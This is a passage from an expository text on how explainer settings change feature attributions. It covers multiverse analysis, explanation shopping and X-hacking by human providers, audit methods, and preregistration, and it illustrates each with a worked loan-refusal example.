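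The admissible set contains the configurations that someone can defend for a stated purpose before seeing their results. The lender has to fix this set in advance because it could otherwise drop configurations whose results were inconvenient. If the missed payment raises the applicant's score under every configuration in the set, the lender can say so without settling which configuration is best. But if the leading reason changes between configurations, a notice that names only one depends on a choice that nobody has justified.

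### The SAM study

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) call *SAM* the first systematic study of how settings affect explanations. A catalogue of evaluation measures from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists two 2019 papers that had already used the idea, but *SAM* was much more thorough.

Bansal and colleagues tested seven explainers, including LIME and SmoothGrad, on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks were ordinary, and the other two had been trained further to ignore tiny changes to pixels. The researchers started from each explainer's default settings, changed one setting at a time, and measured how closely the new heatmap resembled the default one.

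Changing only the random seed changed LIME's heatmaps. Another explainer slides a blank square across the image and records how much the network's confidence falls at each position. When the image showed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of 29 pixels or less gave an empty heatmap, because they never hid enough of the ball to lower the network's confidence. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares marked a region larger than the ball. A user who doesn't know the size of the important object can't tell which square size to use.

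A third explainer looks for the smallest region that, when blurred, destroys the network's confidence. A wider blur made the explainer's heatmaps more scattered for an ordinary network and more compact for the specially trained version of the same network. Someone comparing the two networks could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the blur's width.

Researchers tend to report an explainer's accuracy score averaged over a whole dataset. This hides most of the effect of changing a setting, because the average barely moves if the new setting improves some explanations and spoils others. Bansal and colleagues found large changes for single images. One of their scores measures how well a heatmap locates the main object. Across the settings they tried, the standard deviation of this score for a single image was about half its mean for the ordinary networks and about a third for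 the specially trained ones.

They also found that changing the number of segments into which LIME divides an image moved one accuracy score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. This ratio compares averages over the dataset, so it may understate how much the seed matters for the single image that a user wants explained. If the seed's effects are independent between images, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks the effect about 42-fold, and the ratio for a single image could be as low as 3.

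### What later work adds

Many later papers try to make explainers less sensitive, sometimes by adding another setting. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow a path from a baseline to the image, as Integrated Gradients does. At each step they divide the change in the model's output among the features with the weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

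where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a number the user chooses. Under small changes to the image, the resulting heatmaps moved about 47 times less, on average, than those of the next-best method.

That test varies the input, but changing τ also has a large effect. For the lender's applicant and a baseline of zero, a very small τ gives utilisation all 5.0 points, because its slope is steeper along the whole path. A very large τ gives each feature 2.5 points, as it would for any two-feature model with the same total. Some of the stability at high τ therefore comes from the attributions depending less on the model. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3, where the fidelity and localisation scores were near their best.

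They also tested twelve baselines on two networks. Baselines of a single colour all had fidelity and localisation scores within 8.4 per cent of their group's average. The effects of other baselines depended on the network. Random noise spread evenly over the range of pixel values reduced the overlap between heatmap and object by 31 per cent on one network, but gave the best overlap of all twelve on the other.

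These are again averages over many images, so individual heatmaps may have changed even though the constant colours gave similar results. Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other methods hold because every method used the same baseline. But they tested other baselines only with their own method, so a different baseline could still change the ranking.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have a more complete version of this test. A researcher with a dataset has to decide whom to exclude, how to code the answers and which statistical model to fit, and often several options are reasonable. In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed running the analysis under every reasonable combination and showing all the results, which they called a multiverse analysis. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that the first examples had between 120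 and 210 combinations, while some recent ones have billions.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought the method to machine learning. Their models predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance. They listed nine decisions involved in building such a model, including whether to use race as an input, how to bin age and income, how to split the data for training and testing, and where to set the cutoff. Crossing all the options gave 61,440 models. For each one they calculated a fairness score, the largest gap between racial groups in the model's true positive or false positive rate. The scores ran from 0, perfectly fair by this measure, to 1, the worst possible.

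They then scored every model in 28 ways, changing only which people were in the test data and how those people were grouped by race. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9. Some of the 28 ways leave small racial groups out of the test, a practice that Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. The result is therefore better evidence of how much someone could manipulate a fairness score than of how much defensible evaluations differ.

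The nine decisions differed greatly in importance. How the data was split accounted for 37.5 per cent of the variation in fairness across the models, and the cutoff alone for 8.1 per cent. Another 31.3 per cent came from the interaction between the two, because the best cutoff under one way of splitting was the worst under another. A study that changes one setting at a time, as SAM did, can't detect this interaction.

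No published study seems to have tried every combination of an explainer's main settings and reported all the results. Hwang and colleagues did part of this by varying the seeds and the background data. The tuning tool by Kim and colleagues tries every combination on a list, which amounts to a small multiverse analysis, but it keeps only the configuration with the highest score.

### Running one for an explainer

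The method transfers to explainers with few changes:

1. List every setting, including those the software fills in.
2. For each setting, write down the options and a reason why each suits the purpose. Drop any option without a reason.
3. Cross the remaining options, leaving out combinations that make no sense together.
4. Run the explainer with every configuration, using several seeds if it samples at random.
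5. Report how often each feature's attribution has the same sign, how often it ranks among the top k, its lowest and highest values, and which setting causes most of the variation.

Suppose the lender uses LIME and still has two settings to choose. A feature that is switched "off" could take its value from any of the three reference applicants described earlier, and the kernel width could be 1 or very large. There are only four switch patterns, so LIME can score them all without sampling error. With the very wide kernel, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

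| Reference applicant | Kernel width | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2, d = 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| u = 0.2, d = 0 | very wide | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| u = 0.6, d = 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| u = 0.6, d = 0 | very wide | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| u = 0.2, d = 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| u = 0.2, d = 1 | very wide | 3.0 | 0 |

Utilisation's coefficient ranges from 0.7 to 3.0 across the six configurations, and the missed payment's ranges from 0 to 3.2. Neither is ever negative, so the lender can safely say that neither feature counted in the applicant's favour. Utilisation raises the score in all six configurations, and the missed payment raises it in four. But the missed payment is the leading feature in four configurations and utilisation in the other two, so the lender can't name a leading reason that holds in all six.

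To find which setting is responsible, the lender can calculate

$$V_j=\frac{\text{variance of the average attribution for each option of setting } j}{\text{variance of the attribution over all configurations}}$$

For utilisation, the reference applicant accounts for 98 per cent of the variation and the kernel width for 1 per cent. The rest comes from their interaction, because the width makes no difference when the reference has a missed payment. The lender should therefore focus on choosing the reference rather than the width, at least for this applicant and these two widths.

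With a real model, the lender also needs to know how much the attributions vary between runs with the same settings. In Patel's experiment with binned ages, rerunning LIME changed its ranking of the features more than the binning did. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, make a similar point about multiverses in general. They represent each analysis by a distribution instead of a single number, because two analyses can give the same estimate with very different uncertainty.

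The lender can also report a partial ranking, keeping only the comparisons on which all six configurations agree. Gabriel Laberge and colleagues did this in 2023 with sets of equally good models. Suppose the age of the account had a coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4 in all six configurations. Utilisation would always rank above account age, so the lender could report that comparison. The missed payment would rank above account age in four configurations and below it in two, so the lender would leave that pair unranked.

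### Why the lender should not average the results

Averaging across the six configurations puts utilisation first, at 2.03 against 1.96 for the missed payment, even though the missed payment leads in four of them. A vote would put the missed payment first. Nothing in the table favours either method, and neither result answers a question that an applicant would ask.

The six configurations don't all estimate the same quantity. Saraceno and Calcagnì require every analysis in a multiverse to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, because otherwise the differences between results may only reflect differences in what was estimated. This condition is hard to meet for an explainer, because changing any defining setting changes the target quantity. The configurations can still share a purpose. A lender comparing the applicant with people who have clean records may have no reason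 to prefer one kernel width or one typical level of utilisation over another, so it should vary those settings.

Most of the disagreement goes away if the lender separates the configurations by the question they answer. The missed payment is the leading reason in all four configurations that compare the applicant with people who have clean records. Utilisation is the leading reason in both configurations that compare the applicant with someone who has also missed a payment. If the lender had pooled all six, neither conclusion would have held throughout.

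For the clean-record comparison with the very wide kernel, the lender can also report that the missed payment ranks first above 12 per cent utilisation, the threshold found earlier. This is more informative than any list of tested values because readers can judge whether ordinary approved customers use more than 12 per cent.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) shows on a larger scale how averaging can affect explanations. The study varies the settings of models instead of explainers, but the arithmetic is the same. Bensmail trained 10,000 models to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but their highest-ranked genes were different.

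Bensmail then simulated researchers who train models over a range of regularisation strengths, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. A typical list shared 41 genes with the list from one of the fitted models, and which model depended mainly on where the researcher had centred the range. Few people would expect that choice to affect the biological findings. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the reported list mixed genes from the two kinds of model more fully than the list from any model they had trained. One gene was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 repetitions but in none of the 50 reports.

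Averaging over baselines can go wrong in the same way, unless the question specifies the reference group. Averaging over seeds, however, reduces error because every seed estimates the same quantity.

### Who decides what is admissible

A critic can object that the lender's admissible set is itself an arbitrary choice, and that a different set might lead to a different conclusion. This has happened with multiverses in psychology. Rohrer and colleagues describe a study that ran a very large number of analyses on three datasets and concluded that any link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being is small. Other researchers disputed some of its choices, ran their own multiverse on the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

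The objection is correct, but it weakens some conclusions less than others. A statement that holds for every configuration in the set still holds after a critic removes some of them, so only adding configurations can overturn it. The lender should therefore include the options that an applicant's lawyer would choose, provided it can defend them, and publish the result for each configuration so that others can extend the list. A claim that the leading reason changes needs only two defensible configurations that disagree. Adding configurations cannot overturn that claim, so a critic has to show that one of the two is indefensible.

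The options may also differ in quality. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a few bad options can outweigh the sensible ones. If an analyst has five choices with two options each, and one option in each pair is clearly better, only one of the 32 combinations (3 per cent) uses the better option every time. An average or a histogram over all 32 would mostly describe analyses that include at least one clearly worse option.

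One recommendation is to sort decisions before combining their options. If there is good reason to think a decision's options are equivalent, the analyst can combine them freely with the options for other decisions. If one option is better, the analyst should use it and discard the others. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, the analyst can vary them but should present the results as exploratory.

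For explainers, different random seeds are equivalent. More integration steps and more samples are better than fewer, so the lender should fix both at high enough values and leave them out of the multiverse. A baseline of zero is also worse than a real record for a feature whose categories are stored as number codes. The kernel width usually belongs in the uncertain group, unless the explanation's purpose determines a range.

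### How people misread the results

One multiverse in political science had 3.6 billion analyses. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe the dispute that followed. The original researchers counted how many results were statistically significant and in which direction, and concluded that findings in their field were fragile. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the analyses were unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of the regression they used, and that the results became more stable once most of these were removed. In response, the original researchers put more emphasis on finding out which decisions matter.

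Counting results can lead readers to mistake the most common one for the most likely. From its six configurations, the lender might report that the missed payment is the leading reason with a probability of two thirds. If it added four more reference applicants with clean records and ordinary utilisation, each at both kernel widths, the figure would rise to 12 in 14, though the lender would have learned nothing new about the refusal.

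Rohrer and colleagues discuss the alternative of treating every result in the multiverse as possible, regardless of how often it occurs. This requires every configuration in the set to be defensible, since a single indefensible one can widen the range of results arbitrarily. It also tends to give less exciting conclusions, which may be why people prefer to count how often each result occurs.

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse: criticising a published result, persuading sceptics that a result is solid, and estimating the true answer. They doubt the last use most. It makes little sense for feature attribution, because there is usually no true attribution to estimate. A multiverse can still help an auditor criticise a lender's stated reason by showing that it disappears under another defensible configuration, or help the lender persuade sceptics that the reason holds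 under other defensible configurations.

The choice of graph also affects how readers interpret the results. Linde and colleagues point out that a smooth curve of all the results leaves out the decisions behind them. Plots that show every decision under every result are already unreadable at 144 analyses. Linde and colleagues propose a tree instead. At each branch, an algorithm splits the analyses by whichever decision best separates high results from low ones. It then prunes branches that explain little, keeping enough to account for, say, 90 per cent of the variation.

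Linde and colleagues take their example from a study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths. In a reduced multiverse of 144 analyses, the tree identified the one combination of four choices that consistently reversed the effect. For the lender's utilisation coefficients, the tree would split twice by reference applicant and never by kernel width. Linde and colleagues call the 90 per cent figure a value judgement, and recommend fixing it in advance or admitting that it came from exploring the data.

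### Keeping the cost down

Writing the code for a multiverse used to be a large part of the work. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a blog post about the paper by Rohrer and colleagues, observes that an AI coding agent can already replicate a paper's analyses, and that having it find and vary the decision points is a small further step. An agent can just as easily produce a long list of options, so the reasons for each option matter more. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several fields, includes evaluating defensibility and equivalence among the main steps.

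Computing time still limits how many decisions can be tested this way. Hwang and colleagues needed about ten seconds per explanation. At that speed, running 24 configurations with five seeds each would take 20 minutes for a single disputed refusal, which is easily worth it, but 125 days for 9,000 borrowers on the same hardware.

Simson and colleagues tested whether they could save computation by analysing only random samples of their 61,440 models. A 1 per cent sample was enough to identify the decisions that mattered most. Its estimates of each decision's importance had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The sample was much worse at ranking the minor decisions, where the rank correlation was only 0.53.

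A sample can't prove that a statement holds for every configuration. If the lender tests 614 randomly chosen configurations out of 61,440 and finds no exceptions, it can be 95 per cent confident only that exceptions make up less than about 0.5 per cent of the full set, which could still be 300 configurations. It should report that the statement held in all 614 configurations it tried.

A lender with many applicants can combine the two approaches. It first runs a random sample of configurations on a few hundred applicants to find the settings that matter, then tries every combination of those settings for each disputed refusal. It should check results for individual applicants before dropping a setting, because a setting with little effect on average may still change the leading reason for some of them.

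## Picking the settings that give a wanted explanation

Anyone who runs an explainer under many configurations to test a conclusion also learns which configuration gives the most convenient answer. Explanation shopping means trying several configurations, methods or models and reporting the one whose explanation suits the reporter, which can be done without falsifying any numbers.

Suppose the lender would rather blame the missed payment than utilisation, because an applicant might argue that utilisation rose only when a card company cut their credit limit. The lender can compare the applicant with the person who has a clean record and uses 60 per cent of their credit, which gives the missed payment a share of 3.1 and utilisation 0.7. If the lender hoped to sell a debt-consolidation loan, it could compare the applicant with the light borrower who has a missed payment, and utilisation would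 get the whole 3.0. Both calculations are correct, but in each case the lender chose the comparison for its result.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe several reasons a provider might want a particular explanation, including to hide discrimination, avoid blame for an accident or sell something. For example, a rejected job applicant might read that they lacked a programming language, next to an advertisement for a course in it. To get that explanation, the provider can switch explainers, change the settings, or rerun an explainer that samples at random. Goethals and colleagues stress that the chosen explanation is still technically correct.

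Similar behaviour can have different motives. A lender that runs ten configurations and sends out the explanation least likely to be challenged is selecting deliberately. A researcher who adjusts the settings until the explanation looks sensible may not mean to mislead anyone, but has still chosen the settings by their result. A developer who tries ten configurations and reports all ten, or says that the one shown came from exploration, has done nothing wrong.

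Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a definition that leaves motive out. It covers "what if" explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed a decision. Let 𝓔(x) be all the explanations that the permitted models and methods can produce for a record x, ranked by a fixed criterion. An explanation e is cherry-picked if a better one was available:

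$$\exists\,e'\in\mathcal E(x):\quad \operatorname{rank}_x(e')<\operatorname{rank}_x(e)$$

In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. She would also have got it if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been 31. A bank that promises the explanation with the fewest changes has to give her the first, which reveals that her sex mattered. But if the bank measures distance on rescaled features, the second is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. A bank that chooses its criterion after seeing both explanations can report the second and show that it is the best by that criterion. Feature attributions usually have no agreed ranking, so this definition applies to them only once somebody has fixed a rule in advance.

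### How many tries it takes

Suppose each of 20 configurations has a 10 per cent chance of giving a favourable explanation, and the results are independent. The probability that at least one is favourable is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The probability is usually lower than this in practice because the configurations' results are correlated. They share the model and the record, and often most of their settings, so if one gives an unfavourable result, similar ones probably will too. If the 20 configurations fell into four groups of five that always agreed, the shopper would have only four independent tries, and the probability would drop to 34 per cent. For the lender's applicant, changing the kernel width never changed the leading reason, so the six configurations in the earlier table amounted to three.

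Random seeds are an exception because, with everything else fixed, each rerun is an independent draw. If a feature reaches the top three in one in five runs, it has an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten reruns. Drawing more samples per run removes most of the opportunity to pick a favourable seed, but people can still try several baselines and keep the one that gives the explanation they want.

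Someone who understands the explainer needs fewer tries than calculated to get the explanation they want. A lender who knew how much the explanation depended on the reference applicant would change that applicant rather than the kernel width.

### Preferring the explanation that looks right

Choosing settings by how the explanations look was once standard advice. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) suggests having experts in the subject inspect an explainer's results to select its settings.

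Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what practitioners do when explanations conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, looked at five pairs of conflicting explanations of predictions from a model that predicts whether a defendant has a high risk of reoffending. They said which explanation they would rely on and why.

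When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input only 7 per cent. For about a third of their reasons, participants cited the theory behind a method or how recent it was. In 32 per cent, they said one explanation matched intuition better, and in 23 per cent, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Krishna and colleagues also asked about everyday work, and fourteen people said they ran into such disagreements. Seven of them settled these with personal rules of thumb, and five had no clear way to settle them. The paper's introduction gives this as 86 per cent of participants, but that is twelve people out of fourteen. Although the survey is several years old, Dembinsky and colleagues still chose their explainer settings by inspecting examples in 2026.

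One participant said that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. A developer should investigate such an explanation, but someone who picks the explanations that match their intuition may discard it.

Searching for a match also weakens the evidence that the match provides. Suppose a researcher expects a model to rely on a certain feature. Each configuration has a 30 per cent chance of ranking that feature first if the model relies on it, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the researcher chooses one configuration in advance and it ranks the feature first, the result favours the researcher's belief by three to one. If the researcher instead tries up to 20 independent configurations and stops at the first match, the chance of finding one is almost 100 per cent if the model relies on the feature and 88 per cent if it doesn't, so a match favours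 the belief by only 1.14 to one.

### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, everyone has the same interests, as when developers debug their own model, and having several explanations to choose from can help. In an adversarial context, interests conflict. For example, a bank that explains why it refused an application knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank gains most from an explanation that nobody can contest.

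People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to be truthful, since a false explanation may lose them trust later. Bordt and colleagues point out that this incentive can disappear when the parties deal only once, or when the recipient has no sensible way to test the explanation. Both are often true for a declined loan applicant.

The bank can vary the explainer, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and it can defend many of these options. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different "what if" explanations for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features.

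To illustrate the choice of reference data, they use an artificial dataset with two groups, which they suggest thinking of as men and women, and a label for who gets credit. They used SHAP twice to explain the same person's result from the same model, first with only that person's group as the reference data and then with the whole dataset. The change moved the attribution almost entirely from one feature to another.

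The lender's earlier comparison with someone who had also missed a payment had the same effect. This matters most for protected traits. If a bank compares a declined woman only with other women, SHAP gives her sex a share of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. An auditor looking for discrimination should check whether the background data include people who differ in that trait.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable in adversarial contexts. An examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, on data the examiner chooses. Even with full access to the code and training data, the examiner could not tell which explanation was correct.

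### Replies to Bordt and colleagues

A lender can exploit this ambiguity for a particular applicant only if it can still choose the settings when it writes the explanation. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or publish them. With each explanation, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify that the lender used that model and those settings without seeing the model.

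The random samples depend on a number the lender committed to earlier and another the applicant supplies, so the lender can't keep rerunning LIME to get an explanation it wants. For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes, and checking one took 0.12 seconds.

Committing to the settings in advance stops a lender from tailoring them to each applicant. But the lender could first try several kernel widths on past applicants and commit to the one that tends to give reasons it is comfortable with. The proof would then confirm only that the lender used the settings it had committed to. Somebody other than the lender needs to help choose the settings, or at least see why the lender chose them.

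Others question whether explanations are useless once an examiner can query the model. *XAudit* (2022) finds that explanations can greatly reduce the average number of queries an auditor needs to learn whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The results cover linear models and decision trees. The reduction is of little use if the provider can invent the explanations.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They doubt that "what if" explanations chosen by the provider usually supply that information, and they suggest letting applicants test a limited number of changes of their own.

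Suppose the lender approves scores up to 2.0. The declined applicant could query the model with two versions of their record, one without the missed payment, which scores 1.6, and one with utilisation at 20 per cent, which scores 2.0. These queries would show that either change alone would have been enough for approval, which no attribution in the earlier tables shows. This is consistent with Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the model directly, and lets someone who isn't an auditor use it. An applicant who can make only a few queries may still miss the feature that matters.

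The line between cooperative and adversarial contexts is also less clear than it looks. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends explanations against critics who call them mere rationalisations, and Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative to a degree. But Goethals and colleagues describe hospitals that could use explanations to hide mistakes or promote expensive treatments. A lender, meanwhile, may have some reason to give a declined applicant useful advice, because it may want the applicant to return as a customer.

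The result mentioned earlier, that useful local explanations can't exist for arbitrarily complex functions, applies in both contexts. Günther, Szabados, Bordt and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They count an explanation as informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. SHAP passes this test for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. One remedy they propose is for the provider to state a region around the record in which the explanation holds. In an adversarial context, someone would then have to check that statement.

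### Shopping among models

Bordt and colleagues also treat scientific research as cooperative, but a scientist who needs a publishable result may benefit from one explanation more than another. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *X-Hacking*. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report those that give a significant result. In X-hacking, an analyst searches for a model that predicts well and also has the desired explanation.

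Their first experiment used 23 standard datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings and used SHAP to find its most important feature. They then let an automated tool build other models for an hour, and looked for any that were more accurate than the forest but didn't rank that feature in the top three. They found none on about a third of the datasets. On a similar share, almost every more accurate model left the feature out of its top three. An honest analyst who picked the most accurate model for those datasets would probably have reported different top features too, so the forest's ranking was unusual.

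The second experiment searched deliberately for models with high accuracy and a low SHAP value for a chosen feature. It ran for 12 hours on each of 92 features, the top four from every dataset. For 20 of them, the search found no defensible model, meaning one that was accurate enough compared with the forest. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that those features resist X-hacking, but it may only mean that the forest was hard to beat on some datasets. Five such datasets would account for all 20 features, since each dataset contributed four.

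On 15 of the 23 datasets, the search pushed the top feature out of the top three within an hour, and on 14 of those it took less than six minutes. For a heart disease dataset, several models that were more accurate than the forest reversed the apparent effect of a person's height. An analyst could have published one of them as evidence that being tall protects the heart, without mentioning that other models showed the opposite or no effect.

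These experiments varied the models and the data preparation but always used Kernel SHAP with 50 background records as the explainer. They therefore don't measure how much someone could change the explanation of a fixed model. A lender explaining a past refusal can't legitimately switch to another model, so X-hacking is a bigger concern for research findings and for companies choosing which model to deploy.

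How vulnerable a feature is depends on how much of its information other features share. The debt-collection flag described earlier is 1 for exactly the applicants with a missed payment, so a model that uses the flag instead gives each applicant the same score as before. With a baseline of zero, the missed payment's share falls from 2.2 to 0, and the flag gets the 2.2. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated such transfers with simulated data, and argue that any transfer would reduce the model's accuracy if all the features were independent.

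Even when features are independent, someone can try different baselines until one gives the wanted explanation. The choice of baseline can change the lender's leading reason even if utilisation and missed payments are completely unrelated. A dataset that resists X-hacking may therefore still leave plenty of room to choose a convenient explainer setting.

Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking outside their experiments. Hinns and colleagues call cherry-picking "a real and present risk", but the banker in their example is fictional and their tests are simulations. This research shows that explanation shopping is easy, but we don't know how often it happens.

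### Comparing a reported explanation with the alternatives

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer test for X-hacking by building many plausible models from the raw data, plotting the feature's attribution in each, and seeing where the published value falls. A value at the extreme end would be consistent with X-hacking. An auditor can check explainer settings the same way, by running every configuration in an admissible set on the lender's model.

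Suppose the lender reports a share of 0.7 for utilisation. That is the lowest value among the six configurations in the earlier table, and the highest is 3.0, so the auditor should ask why the lender chose that reference applicant. But if the notice states only that the missed payment was the main reason, the auditor would see nothing unusual even if the lender had picked its settings to get that result, because four of the six configurations give the same main reason.

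Hinns and colleagues found that this is a general problem. They explained a random forest's predictions on census data with DiCE, which searches partly at random. In some runs they kept it from changing sex, relationship or marital status, as a provider hiding discrimination might. They compared restricted and unrestricted runs on standard quality measures, such as the number of features changed. Changing the random seed often made more difference than the restriction did, and the restricted explanations often fell near the middle of the range. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones.

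A more direct check would be to count how often the suspicious features appear. If one in five explanations from unrestricted runs included sex, relationship or marital status, a set of 20 independent explanations would omit all three only about 1 per cent of the time. The provider might still have an innocent reason for omitting them. Advice on how to get a loan next time should leave out sex, because the applicant can't be expected to change it, but an explanation meant for contesting the decision shouldn't leave it out.

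The size of the audit matters too. In another test, the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided the same three features. There were no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases misses the problem about 43 per cent of the time, and needs 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

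What an auditor can check depends on access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and decisions only | look for contradictions between them | the model, the settings and the alternatives |
| Queries to the model, plus suitable reference data | run other configurations and test decisions directly | the lender's own settings, unless it states them |
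| Code, data, settings and seeds | reproduce the reported explanation exactly | runs that the lender discarded |

An auditor who sees only explanations and decisions can still catch some false claims. If a lender says its model simply adds up points for each feature, the same cut in utilisation must lower every applicant's score by the same amount. Explanations that put the effect at 1.5 for one applicant and 0.6 for another would disprove the claim.

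Such a check would miss most false explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that checking whether local explanations match a model can require an enormous number of cases when each explanation covers only a small region. If a region contains one person in a million, a pool of 10,000 other applicants has about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone in it. The proof covers methods such as LIME but not SHAP, which doesn't specify a region.

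Honest lenders can also produce unusual values. If they picked at random from the auditor's configurations, 50 out of 1,000 notices would fall in the most extreme 5 per cent. A lender that uses one unusual configuration for everybody may have every notice fall there without tailoring any of them. Settings that change from one applicant to the next without a stated reason are more suspicious, but the auditor can detect such changes only if the lender records the settings for every notice.

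Even an exact reproduction shows only that the stated configuration gives the reported result. If the lender tried 19 other configurations first, the auditor won't find them in the code the lender hands over. The auditor can rule this out only if the lender recorded its chosen settings before seeing any results.

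## Fixing and reporting settings in advance

Preregistration means recording a dated analysis plan, which the analyst cannot later change, before anyone sees the results. Readers can then tell which choices the analyst planned and which came after the results. If the lender had registered its reference applicant before the declined applicant applied, nobody could accuse it of choosing that reference to suit the case.

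A poor comparison is still poor after it has been registered. If the lender registered the person with a clean record and 60 per cent utilisation as the reference for everyone, the notices would tell applicants how they differ from a heavy borrower, which few of them want to know. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, similarly warn that a researcher can preregister a predictive model that optimises a measure with little bearing on real use.

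### From psychology to machine learning

Medical researchers were registering clinical trials long before psychologists adopted the practice. Psychology changed after a large project repeated published studies and reported in 2015 that 97 per cent of the originals had found statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts this history and adds that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This could be because planning reduces selective reporting, or because careful researchers are more likely to preregister, a possibility that Hofman and colleagues raise.

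*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) offers a draft list of questions for natural language processing researchers to answer before a study, including which parameter settings they will use. It reports finding only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) suggests stating in advance the range of settings a researcher will search, or the rule for choosing among them. The paper also recommends multiverse analysis, because a registered plan usually tests only one combination of the possible choices.

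Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage form. Before training a model, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, the features, the test data and the measure of success. After finalising the model but before testing it, the researcher records the method and seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the earlier answers. They show why the form is needed with a model of how posts spread on social media. Predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts gave an accuracy close to 100 per cent, while predicting the number of re-posts gave an R² of about 35 per cent. A researcher who tried both could report only the first.

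The researchers tried the preregistration form on six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students' plans were too vague at first. Three struggled to specify how they would fill in missing values, and one wanted to register two versions of the problem. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. All but one saw benefits in preregistration. The trial shows that people can fill in the form without understanding the reason for it, but it was too small to show that the form improves research, and it had no comparison group.

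Vaccaro argues for preregistering experiments in which language models replace human participants. Her example is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Other researchers had argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily search for a result without anyone noticing. She adds that researchers now widely accept registration for reviews of existing studies, where reanalysis costs almost nothing.

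Her reply is right about the temptation, but registration alone doesn't remove it. Someone can run trials that take little compute first and register afterwards, which is why her template also includes a question about earlier trials. Explainers also take little compute to rerun, and the case for registration is stronger for them. A declined applicant can't rerun the lender's explainer without access to the lender's model, whereas anyone who doubts a small experiment on a public model can repeat it.

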